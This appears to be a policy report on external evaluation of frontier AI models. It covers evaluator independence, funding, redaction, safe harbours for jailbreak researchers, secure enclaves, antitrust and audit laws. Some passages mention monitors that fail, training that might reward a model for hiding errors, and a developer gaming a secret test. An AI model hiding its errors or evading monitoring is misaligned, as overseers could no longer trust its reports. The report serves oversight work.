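The Forum's members work with the AEF-1 standard, a set of minimum operating conditions with a list of questions about how an evaluation was done and what conflicts of interest the evaluator had. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters. AEF-1 can't force a developer to provide anything, so it works mainly through disclosure. The public knows how little time SecureBio had with Astra, and that it reduced the scope of its assessment, because SecureBio answered these questions.

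On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluators, which sets out five minimum conditions. By mid-October more than 200 people had signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. They signed as individuals, so their signatures don't commit their employers or make those employers members of the Forum. The table compares the conditions with what the two companies are known to have agreed or announced.

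| The letter's condition | OpenAI's four agreements | Anthropic's plans |
|---|---|---|
| **Independence:** no ownership, other significant business or payment tied to findings; full editorial control | Evaluators reach their own conclusions, but OpenAI can redact evidence. Goodfire's work mainly serves OpenAI's researchers | Accenture also promotes Anthropic's products. Anthropic may approve reports by firms new to it |
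| **Several viewpoints:** multiple expert organisations, free to say where they disagree | Four organisations, but they mostly study different questions | One announced, with others in talks |
| **Transparency:** open methods, findings and terms; direct contact with the board; narrow, time-limited redaction | Apollo can describe its terms and limits. No time limit on redactions or contact with the board reported | Rules on reporting unsettled in September |
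| **Protection from retaliation:** safeguards against lawsuits and loss of funding | No such protection reported. METR doesn't take OpenAI's money | No such protection reported. Anthropic pays Accenture directly |
| **Access:** equal to that of highly privileged employees, except for customers' and other third parties' data | Selected models and records, approved staff and no Slack | Promised, but the details are not public |

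OpenAI comes closest to meeting the condition on the number of evaluators, but meets only part of it, because organisations that study different questions can't easily contradict each other. If Apollo and METR both examined the same training run and disagreed, readers would learn more than they will from two reports on separate questions.

Transluce's position shows how little leverage evaluators have. Its chief executive, its chief scientist and Stosz all signed the letter, yet Transluce accepted a pilot that it openly describes as falling short of employee-like access, according to EconoTimes. Refusing would have protected the principle but left OpenAI's alignment tests without this outside review. Accepting the pilot and publishing its limits seems the better choice for a first contract. Accepting the same limits in a second contract would be harder to defend, because the developer would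 already know that evaluators will sign anyway.

### Who pays

METR has largely avoided the problem of payment by raising money elsewhere. CNBC (2026) reports that METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Donors may pay these commitments over several years, so METR's annual budget has not necessarily grown fivefold. METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face incident, and says it doesn't accept payment from AI companies or their employees.

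METR does accept some free use of the companies' products, which saves it large computing costs. It has acknowledged that this and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with developers. Refusing fees removes one source of pressure, but an evaluator still depends on developers for access to new models.

Commercial evaluators can have financial reasons to soften their reports. Vals AI, which tests how well models perform tasks in particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million from investors, who presumably expect it to find customers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report. Even an evaluator that keeps its contract might be tempted by a larger deal, such as an acquisition. According to thezvi, The Information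 reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is a good sign of Goodfire's independence, but the possibility of such an offer could still influence another firm's report.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly and justifies this by the urgency of the work, but says that funding should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". At Brundage and colleagues' minimum of $1 million for an AAL-2 audit, one audit a year for each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord would cost at least $6 million a year. Developers that have raised tens of billions of dollars could easily afford that. The difficulty is paying an evaluator without giving the developer leverage over the evaluator.

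The six companies could pay into a common fund, but this would help only if the developers didn't control its board. The same condition applies to the consortium that Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed. Thomas's proposed charge on companies that sell computing power would make the fund less dependent on the developers. A government could also fund evaluators from taxes, although its priorities can change after an election.

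None of these arrangements would give an evaluator access to a model. Even if a fund paid METR to examine one, the developer could refuse. Common funding would therefore work best if developers had to accept the evaluators it paid for.

### Who controls the report

Amodei had promised publication without editorial control, but Reuters reported on 13 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two people familiar with the contract talks. Both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October, though by 8 October Anthropic had apparently softened its position towards some evaluators. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

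Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the two sides got to know each other. Anthropic didn't make clear in its reply whether Faculty counts as new. OpenAI said it wanted the right to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

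A company with a right of approval can stop a report from appearing at all, whereas a right of redaction only lets it remove passages from a report that still comes out, and readers can see that something is missing. Anthropic's rule for new firms is therefore the more restrictive of the two as written, even though Amodei made the stronger promise. The rule also applies when an evaluator is probably least able to object, because the evaluator has no record with the company and wants further work.

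Redaction can still remove important evidence, because much of what a company regards as a trade secret is also evidence about risk. If Apollo concluded that training rewarded a model for hiding its errors, the best evidence would be a description of how the reward worked, which would also be useful to a competitor. OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove it. Under the terms thezvi quotes, OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. Readers would learn that the evidence existed, but they couldn't check whether it supported Apollo's conclusion.

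Apollo faces a stricter rule about what employees tell it. It can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In the example of the failed monitor, an approved engineer might tell Apollo about the week in August. If OpenAI declines to confirm the account and the monitoring records for that week are outside the agreed scope, Apollo can't publish what the engineer said. It can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and that this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule guards against employees who are mistaken or repeating rumours, but it would be fairer if a refusal to confirm automatically gave Apollo access to the records that could settle the matter.

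Apollo calls its right to describe these restrictions "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the pilot. This modest right is useful because, without it, readers could not tell a report based on half the relevant evidence from one based on all of it. Evaluators can also censor themselves, whatever the contract allows. METR and Redwood said they stood by the findings of the Hugging Face report, but that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted it.

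### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company depends on employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, say they were dismissed because of their contact with outside evaluators. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the two organisations investigating the Hugging Face attack.

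Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He feared that the company would cut corners on safety as a result. He also said that in his last week he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had, in effect, already promised. OpenAI replied that it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

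The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Someone can break a confidentiality rule by giving an evaluator badly needed information. The dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators even if OpenAI had every right to make them.

A contract could reduce that risk by stating what employees may tell evaluators without asking first. OpenAI's list of approved staff partly does this for the people on it. Everyone else has a reason to keep quiet, including people who know about problems their managers haven't noticed. After the November announcement, Korbak described Altman's promise as "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

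### When a contract ends

The press coverage of the four agreements doesn't report who may end them early, or what an evaluator may publish if that happens. Suppose OpenAI cancelled Apollo's pilot after two months because of a genuine security scare. Apollo might have a worrying but incomplete result, and if the right to publish applied only to finished reports, the public might never hear of it. A better clause would let the evaluator publish its findings so far, subject to the usual redactions, along with the date and stated reason for the cancellation.

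A developer can usually drop an evaluator by letting the contract run out. Transluce's second assessment is only an intention, and METR's depends on further agreement, so OpenAI could drop either one without breaking a contract. Longer contracts would help, as would agreeing a date for each renewal decision and publishing the reasons for any decision not to renew. In its letter, the Forum asks for funding that continues after an unflattering report, but it doesn't specifically ask for access to continue too.

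### Testing without a contract

Anyone can pay to use a released model and test it without negotiating a contract, but they must accept the developer's terms of service, which typically forbid attempts to get around the model's safeguards. That rule applies equally to criminals and to a researcher who tries 500 jailbreaks to measure how often they work. The company may see only a suspicious pattern of requests and close the researcher's account.

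In late 2023 Reid Southen, a film concept artist, found that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of frames from well-known films. After he criticized Midjourney for this, the company banned him, and banned him again when he opened a new account.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed two protections. With a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. With a technical safe harbour, it also protects them from losing their accounts. The technical safe harbour may matter more, because a company can close an account in seconds without going to court. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

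One objection is that attackers would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could vet applicants, or that companies could offer a transparent appeal after a ban. University vetting takes the choice away from the company, but it may exclude researchers without an institution, such as Southen. Anyone can appeal, but a researcher who wins after three months may find that the company has already replaced the model.

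Safe harbours remain mostly voluntary in 2026. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to create an exemption in American copyright law for this kind of research. The Copyright Office had reasoned that the main obstacle was companies' control over accounts rather than copyright law. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a safe harbour for AI research, but it protects researchers only from companies that adopt it for their own systems. No common safe harbour covering all the main frontier developers appears to exist as of 4 December 2026. The Forum's letter asks for protection from retaliatory lawsuits, but only for embedded evaluators.

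Some developers invite outsiders to attack their models and pay them for the weaknesses they find. This gives testers permission, but it can also impose the same kind of confidentiality terms as a contract. For example, OpenAI's 2025 bounty for defeating GPT-5's biology safeguards required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. A safe harbour, even without a prize, would have been better for a tester who wanted to warn the public about a weakness.

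A safe harbour protects researchers only when they test models they can already use. It doesn't give them an unfiltered or unreleased version, so SecureBio would still have needed a contract to test Astra before its release. Researchers can avoid account bans by studying models with public weights. They can run these on their own computers for as long as they like, but their findings may not apply to the closed models that most need checking.

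## Why developers restrict access, and how outsiders can test without leaks

Developers have good reasons to be careful about who uses their unreleased models and shared tests. But a consortium needs a stronger argument for excluding all non-members than for requiring everyone to handle material carefully. If an outsider who takes the same precautions as a member would pose no more danger, the danger justifies requiring those precautions but not excluding the outsider.

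### Dangerous content

A good test of whether a model can help someone make a virus may itself contain information that would help, and the model's answers can be more dangerous than the questions. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its safety filters will learn what harm the model can do and how to get past the filters. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack. They think leaks are unlikely, but one leak could do a lot of damage.

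The risk of leaking dangerous information is the best reason for restricting access, and it would rule out a university laboratory where 20 students share a password. But it is a weak basis for favouring developers over outsiders, because working for a company that builds frontier models is little evidence that someone can be trusted with a virology protocol. The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessors may be especially helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where developers may lack the data or expertise. Some of those assessors probably have more practice at protecting such material than the developers do.

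A consortium could therefore vet people rather than employers. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries already use, including background checks, accounts that switch off automatically, and records of who opened which file. Companies can also divide the work so that the person who writes the virology tasks cannot fine-tune the model. An evaluator could read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room at the developer's office.

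Test results can also be shared at different levels of detail. Brundage and colleagues suggest a summary or redacted report for the public and a full one for the company's board, its executives and sometimes regulators. The public might learn that a model gave useful help with four of the ten steps in a dangerous procedure, while a regulator would also learn which four.

### Leaked test questions

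When test questions leak, the direction of the error in the score depends on who has them and what they do with them.

Suppose the developer's rules require stronger safeguards once a model scores 60% on the secret set of 300 virology questions. An outsider carelessly posts 60 of the questions and answers online, and a model that would have scored 50% memorises them. It now gets all 60 right, along with half of the other 240, so it scores 60%. The result is a false alarm, which is a nuisance but errs on the side of caution.

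A developer with the same 60 questions could train its model to refuse them. A model that would have scored 70% would then get none of the 60 right and 168 of the other 240, which lowers its score to 56%. The developer could then release a dangerous model without the safeguards its own rules require. An outside evaluator couldn't lower the score this way, because it doesn't train the model.

On a test of good behaviour, such as MLCommons's AILuminate, either kind of leak could make a model look safer than it is. Careless outsiders are a bigger problem for this kind of test.

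Since developers can misuse the questions too, a neutral keeper could hold them and run them for evaluators. In the earlier example, a non-profit had a contract to test the model with its filters off but had never seen the questions. The keeper could send all 300 through the non-profit's account, then give the non-profit the score and the full transcripts for ten questions, which the keeper would retire. The non-profit could check the 58% score and some of the marking without holding the test. At ten questions per audit, 30 audits would use up the set, so somebody would have to pay experts to write replacements.

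As with AILuminate, the developer could still keep the questions that reach its servers, and outsiders would find it hard to check any promise to delete them.

### A secret test on a secret model

Secure enclaves could close most of that gap. An enclave is a protected part of a computer's hardware in which a program can run without even the computer's owner being able to read its data. For the virology test, it would work roughly like this:

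1. The developer and the keeper agree on a program that loads the model, asks the 300 questions, marks the answers and releases only the total. Both inspect the code.
2. An operator starts the program in an enclave. The hardware produces a signed record containing a fingerprint of the program, and both sides compare it with the code they approved. If somebody has added a line that copies the questions, the fingerprints won't match.
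3. The developer sends the model's weights in encrypted form, and the keeper does the same with the questions. Each releases its decryption key only to the enclave that passed the check.
4. The enclave decrypts both and runs the test.
5. The enclave releases the result, 174 correct answers out of 300, and erases everything else.

The test hides the questions from the developer and the weights from the keeper of the questions, but both still have to trust the company that made the chip. The keeper also needs to know that the developer supplied the right model, so the program could release a fingerprint of the weights for an auditor to compare with the version customers use.

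In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy technology, piloted this kind of test with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute. They used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of a secret one. The pilot is evidence that the procedure can work, but not that it is practical for a frontier model, which needs many more chips. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once. They think such privacy tools must become easier to operate and more efficient on large computations before evaluators can rely on them at scale.

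An enclave that releases only a total is also poorly suited to exploratory testing. The evaluator can confirm the 58%, but can't tell whether the model refused a question, misunderstood it or was marked down because of a bad rubric. Testers who need to read one answer before choosing the next question would need a program that lets them see more.

Zero-knowledge proofs are another possibility. The developer commits to a particular model by publishing a fingerprint of it, then runs the test and produces a mathematical proof that the answers came from that model. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. This would stop a developer from quietly substituting a safer model. However, the developer has to see the questions to run them, so the proof doesn't keep the test secret. Producing the proof also takes far more computing power than running the model.

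### Weights and trade secrets

Anyone who stole a copy of a model's weights could run it without safeguards, which is a good reason not to give copies to evaluators. Evaluators rarely need them anyway. Charnock and colleagues recommend structured access, in which the weights stay on the developer's computers and evaluators send instructions through an interface. The interface can allow some grey-box and even white-box analysis.

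Some secrets can leak through a model's interface. An evaluator who sees enough log-probabilities may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its design. But a customer who gets log-probabilities could do the same, so a company that sells them has a weak case for refusing them to an auditor.

The worry about evaluators carrying secrets to a rival applies even more to a developers' consortium, because its members are rivals. If METR learned a clever training method at OpenAI, it would have no model of its own to use it on, whereas Google could use it on its own models. The trade-secret argument therefore supports neutral evaluators more than it supports a pool that only developers can join.

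Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of an audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Where that is too risky, an AI system could read the material and summarise it for the auditors. An auditor might ask it whether any training run had rewarded a model for hiding errors. This could work well, but if the developer supplied the AI system, the auditor would be relying on a product of the company it was examining. The auditor could first test the system by planting a few examples of such rewards in the material and checking whether the system found them.

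Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and the security firms they hire to break into their networks. The comparison is fair for access. But a possible buyer doesn't want to publish what it finds, so that example is less useful for working out how to settle disputes over redaction.

The Frontier Model Forum raises the harder objection that exact replication may be impossible when a test depends on a company's intellectual property or on infrastructure it can't share securely. In such cases the developer's staff could run the test while the evaluator watched and chose some of the inputs. That is weaker than an independent rerun, but much better than relying on the company's own announcement of its results.

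### Staff time and release dates

Outside testing takes up employees' time. Charnock and colleagues note that the people with experience of the necessary safeguards may be too busy to help, and suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation.

They also argue that the benefits of wider access might outweigh these drawbacks, since companies often invite outside assessors even when no law requires it. This doesn't quite follow, because a company's decision to give an evaluator it likes a week of access doesn't show that giving a critic six weeks would also be worthwhile.

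Limited staff time justifies only a limit on the number of outside teams. A company that can host four teams has a good reason to turn away a fifth, but not to favor its friends when choosing the four. It could publish its selection criteria, or let an independent body decide which evaluations are most urgent.

Release dates are a weaker excuse for restricting access, because three weeks of testing delays a launch equally whether or not the tester belongs to a consortium. Much of the work can also happen earlier. The Frontier Model Forum says that reviews of a test's design are most valuable early, when the developer can still change the test. An outside virologist could therefore look for bad questions in a test months before the model is ready.

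Only tests that could stop a release have to finish before it. A company that won't leave time for them has put its launch date ahead of the results, perhaps for commercial reasons but not for security reasons. Other work can wait until after release. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to review a system again after major changes or serious incidents, and to state when their earlier conclusions no longer hold.

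### When sharing tests becomes collusion

Competition law (antitrust law in the US) gives developers another reason to be cautious. It can create legal problems for a pool of tests if the members cooperate too closely or shut out their competitors.

In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds, such as price-fixing, without looking closely at their effects. They judge most other cooperation under the "rule of reason", weighing its harms to competition against its benefits to competition. Safety is not a general excuse. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work.

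It would probably be fine for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to share the 300 virology questions if each decided for itself when to release its models. But if they also agreed that none of them would release a model that scores above 60% until all three had safeguards ready, they would be coordinating their release dates. They may have good reasons, but customers would lose the benefit of competition between them.

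Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, an analysis for companies, makes a similar distinction. Reports of weaknesses, malicious uses and defensive techniques resemble the cybersecurity information that companies already share. Discussions of capabilities, release timing, investment in training and technical standards carry more antitrust risk. Even a test score can be sensitive if it reveals to a competitor what an unreleased model can do. A neutral keeper would also help here, because it could give each developer only its own score.

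American law already gives some protection to joint research and standard-setting. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures and standards bodies. Those that notify the government within 90 days normally risk paying only actual damages if they lose a lawsuit, instead of triple damages. To qualify as a standards body, SAFA, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create, would need procedures that provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. The protection for standards bodies doesn't extend to the companies that take part in them, so it gives the three companies only a modest reason to let others in.

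There is little official guidance on how competitors can collaborate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on the subject in December 2024, calling the guidelines' methods outdated, according to the American Action Forum. The two agencies were working on an update in July 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked antitrust experts what the update should cover. For cybersecurity, a joint policy statement from 2014 explains that sharing technical information about threats is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if companies do it properly.

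### The dispute over a waiver

In April 2026 the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said his team monitored collaboration between AI companies, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). The antitrust question became more urgent on 12 September, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that the leading developers slow down together and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety discussions.

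OpenAI disagreed about the waiver. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September that the company didn't need one to work on safety with Anthropic and Google, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. He compared the work to safety cooperation between airlines. The same day, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption, which sounded to him like "moat digging" by companies trying to keep out challengers.

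The Justice Department was more open to discussion. Stanley Woodward, who oversees its antitrust work, said on 17 September that the administration was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. He offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, but none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. A developer that wanted more certainty could also request a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a particular plan.

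Such a letter can't stop a private lawsuit. On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over the alleged agreement to slow down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They accept that each company is allowed to slow down on its own. Their complaint is about the pace of development rather than shared tests, so it gives little indication of whether a common virology test would be legal.

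Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to copy American models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relays a report that the proposal has become part of the annual defence bill. As described, the exemption would protect warnings about threats but wouldn't obviously cover a shared testing facility or auditor certification.

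Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) oppose an exemption, though many would welcome guidance. One thought a standard-setting organisation could work under current law. If that expert and Lehane are right, developers can't plausibly cite antitrust law as a reason to exclude outside evaluators from a shared test.

### When a closed pool shuts competitors out

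Antitrust law may even be a reason to open a testing pool to competitors. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press, a news agency owned by newspapers, because its rules let members obstruct membership applications from their direct competitors. A newspaper without the agency's stories was at a disadvantage, much as an AI developer might be if large customers insisted on a test that only its rivals could use.

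Another expert in the Chamber's survey warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In the 1980s, American manufacturers of steel electrical conduit recruited people to join a fire-safety association and vote against plastic conduit at its annual meeting. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the manufacturers weren't immune from an antitrust suit. Mistral, a French AI developer, already accuses some incumbents of seeking rules that favour them over competitors, according to The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’*.

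Certification carries a similar risk. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a company claimed that a gas association had unfairly refused its burner a seal of approval and that gas suppliers wouldn't provide gas for burners without the seal. The Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed. If SAFA's members jointly refused to work with auditors who lacked its certificate, a rejected auditor could try a similar argument.

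However, the auditor would have a harder case to make than a rival developer would. Antitrust law protects competition, so the auditor would probably have to show that the refusal harmed competition between auditors. A university that wanted to publish a paper would struggle to show that. A developer acting alone can also usually choose whom it deals with. Antitrust law may therefore discourage a joint boycott, but it won't give most evaluators access to a model.

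### The European rules

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also bans agreements that restrict competition, but exempts some whose benefits outweigh the harm. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standard will normally be acceptable if anyone affected can take part in setting it, the process is transparent, nobody has to comply, and access to it is on fair terms. SAFA's plan to begin with three companies and leave Meta out of the first round doesn't fit the first condition very well.

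The competition lawyer Huijts argues in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that Article 101 may allow carefully structured talks on common safety standards if they don't make it harder for competitors to enter the market or grow. Article 102 bans abuse of a dominant position. In the third quarter of 2026, the Commission adopted guidance on how dominant companies might break the law by excluding others, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). This could matter if one company controlled a test that its competitors needed.

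### Which restrictions are justified

| Restriction | Verdict | What would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside the developer gets a copy of the weights | Justified for almost all tests | Analysis through an interface |
| Only vetted people see dangerous material | Justified | The same checks for members and outsiders |
| Live test questions stay secret | Justified, but also against developers | A neutral keeper |
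| Each developer hosts only a few teams at once | Justified | Published criteria for choosing them |
| Only companies that build frontier models may use shared tests | Mostly a convenience | Admission by expertise and security |
| Testing must fit into the last days before a launch | A convenience | An earlier start, or a later launch |

Newly discovered jailbreaks are the main exception, because only developers can fix their models and each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. Once developers have fixed the weakness, that reason no longer applies, and they could give the details to vetted evaluators to check whether the fix works.

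## What laws and government agreements require

If a developer denies an evaluator access merely because outside testing is inconvenient, the evaluator can complain publicly or hope that the law requires access. Legislators and officials wrote many rules about AI auditing in 2026, but few require developers to give anyone access to a model. A rule is of little use to evaluators unless it specifies whether the developer must grant access, who qualifies, what they may see and who reads the results.

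### Laws that American states have passed

Illinois is the only state whose frontier AI law requires audits. SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires frontier developers to undergo annual audits by an independent third party, starting in 2028. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that commented on the bill's wording, also mentions rules on accessing, keeping and publishing the results.

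These rules should let people outside the company read at least part of an audit, but they don't settle how much access the auditor gets. Judging whether a developer's tests were good takes much more access than confirming that it ran them. The developer also hires the auditor, so METR couldn't use the law to demand access to a company that preferred another firm.

California regulates auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026, but neither law requires a developer to have an audit, according to a legal analysis published by Mondaq. From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who offers or carries out a "covered" audit in California to register with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor that checks whether OpenAI follows the safety framework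 it must publish under SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law, would probably have to register, but SecureBio probably wouldn't have to register just to test a model's knowledge of virology.

Registered auditors must follow fairly strict rules on independence. They can't take on an audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they can't evaluate their own earlier work. The law also sets a gap of 12 months for anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit, so an engineer who left Anthropic's security team in March 2029 couldn't audit that team's work until March 2030. Accenture might have trouble showing that it could audit Anthropic objectively, because it promotes Anthropic's products.

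AB 1405 also requires the auditor to describe the limits of its audit and state whether the developer followed its own safety standards. If the developer withheld a month of monitoring records, the report would have to mention a gap that large, but the law gives the auditor no power to obtain the records.

SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for auditors, who can become independent verification organisations (IVOs) if they show the state that they have expertise in assessing AI risks. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding. These reports will help outsiders judge the IVO, but they won't necessarily reveal what it found at any particular developer.

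Hiring an IVO may help a developer in court. If somebody sues over harm caused by a model, the developer's audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, though nobody knows yet how much weight courts will give it. A developer that fears a billion-dollar lawsuit may think a $1 million audit is worth buying even if the benefit is small, but it would then have a reason to look for the least demanding IVO.

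SB 813 also lets companies reuse audits done for other purposes, after a comparison to identify gaps. One example is SOC 2, a common report on how a company protects customers' data. A good SOC 2 report provides useful evidence about security but almost none about whether a model could help someone make a virus. The agency will need to be strict about such gaps, or developers could get the legal benefit without much new scrutiny.

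On 18 September Newsom signed an order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The agency must publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the deadline for opening the register, so the earlier date is uncertain. The order also requires the agency to send the governor recommendations by 16 November 2026 on whether to place IVOs inside frontier developers. If the legislature made that compulsory, California would require developers to admit auditors as well as regulating the auditors themselves.

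New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. As under SB 53, developers must describe how they use outside assessors but don't have to hire any. Virginia has only ordered a study of how it might license auditors.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies extra rules to models with "systemic risk", which normally include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models and test them against attacks. The code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 requires outsiders to do this testing, though the Act itself does not.

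Signing the code is voluntary. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon signed all of it, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on evaluators. Meta refused to sign. A developer that does not sign must still comply with the Act but can try to satisfy the Commission in another way.

A signatory must have independent external evaluators test its model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and good information security, and they must agree to protect confidential information. They don't have to build frontier models or belong to a consortium, so a small non-profit can qualify.

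The requirement to use external evaluators has two exceptions. One applies if the developer's model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through a full assessment. This makes sense for a minor update, but the developer makes the comparison itself and may be wrong about a model that nobody outside the company has tested.

The other exception applies when the developer has searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Evaluators are scarce, so a developer may well find none who are qualified. But it could also reject every applicant after judging their security inadequate. The Commission's AI Office can question that decision, because the developer must justify the absence of external evaluators in its report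 to the office.

The code is less definite about access. Evaluators should get log-probabilities, internal activity, the chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, but only "as appropriate". Gradients are probably unnecessary for a virology quiz and probably necessary for a test for hidden behaviour, but a developer could argue that they are unnecessary for both. Charnock and colleagues proposed their three access levels partly to define "appropriate" more precisely.

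The code also covers testing after a model's release, on terms that are unusually good for evaluators. Signatories must give an adequate number of evaluators free access and publish the criteria for selecting them. They can't train their models on an evaluator's questions and answers without permission, which partly addresses the problem of secret test questions reaching a developer's servers. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules of conduct, whether by suing them or by closing their accounts. One of these rules is to follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

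This is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues wanted, but it has a time limit, and press accounts of OpenAI's November agreements mention no such limit. It protects only evaluators that a signatory has admitted under its criteria, not everyone who pays for an account, so the developer still chooses who is protected.

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model without being chosen by the developer. It can do this if the developer's documents leave doubt about its compliance with the Act, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

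These powers took effect in August 2026. They are much stronger than anything in the American state laws, but they are better suited to investigations than to routine testing before every release. The Commission decides when to use them and whom to appoint. An evaluator that suspects a problem can warn the AI Office but can't make it act. The Act also doesn't promise the public a full account of what the Commission finds.

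### The FRONTIER Act

The American proposal with the clearest right of access for private auditors is still a bill, H.R. 9925. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It was referred to two House committees that day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no later step as of early September. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

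The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), provides for two kinds of outside check. "Large" developers would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. "Very large" ones would also need continuous assessment by a licensed IVO of whether those frameworks are good enough. (These federal IVOs would need a licence to do this work, unlike California's, whose credential is optional.)

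A developer is large if, over the previous three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It is very large if it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion on a powerful model but had no revenue would therefore not be subject to either check.

For the annual audit, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience working with people who understand frontier model safety. It would get timely access to all the records, staff, systems and other information "reasonably necessary" for the audit. However, the developer could require the auditor to work on its premises, and could restrict copying or even note-taking. Without notes, the auditor would have trouble comparing 500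 test transcripts, for example.

IVOs would get similar access on better terms. The developer's security rules would have to be "narrowly tailored", and the IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report. The IVO's work would also cover models used only inside the company, which evaluators can easily miss. The bill doesn't list white-box access or helpful-only versions, so developers and IVOs would still argue about what is reasonably necessary. But the IVO could cite the statute, and a developer that broke it could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

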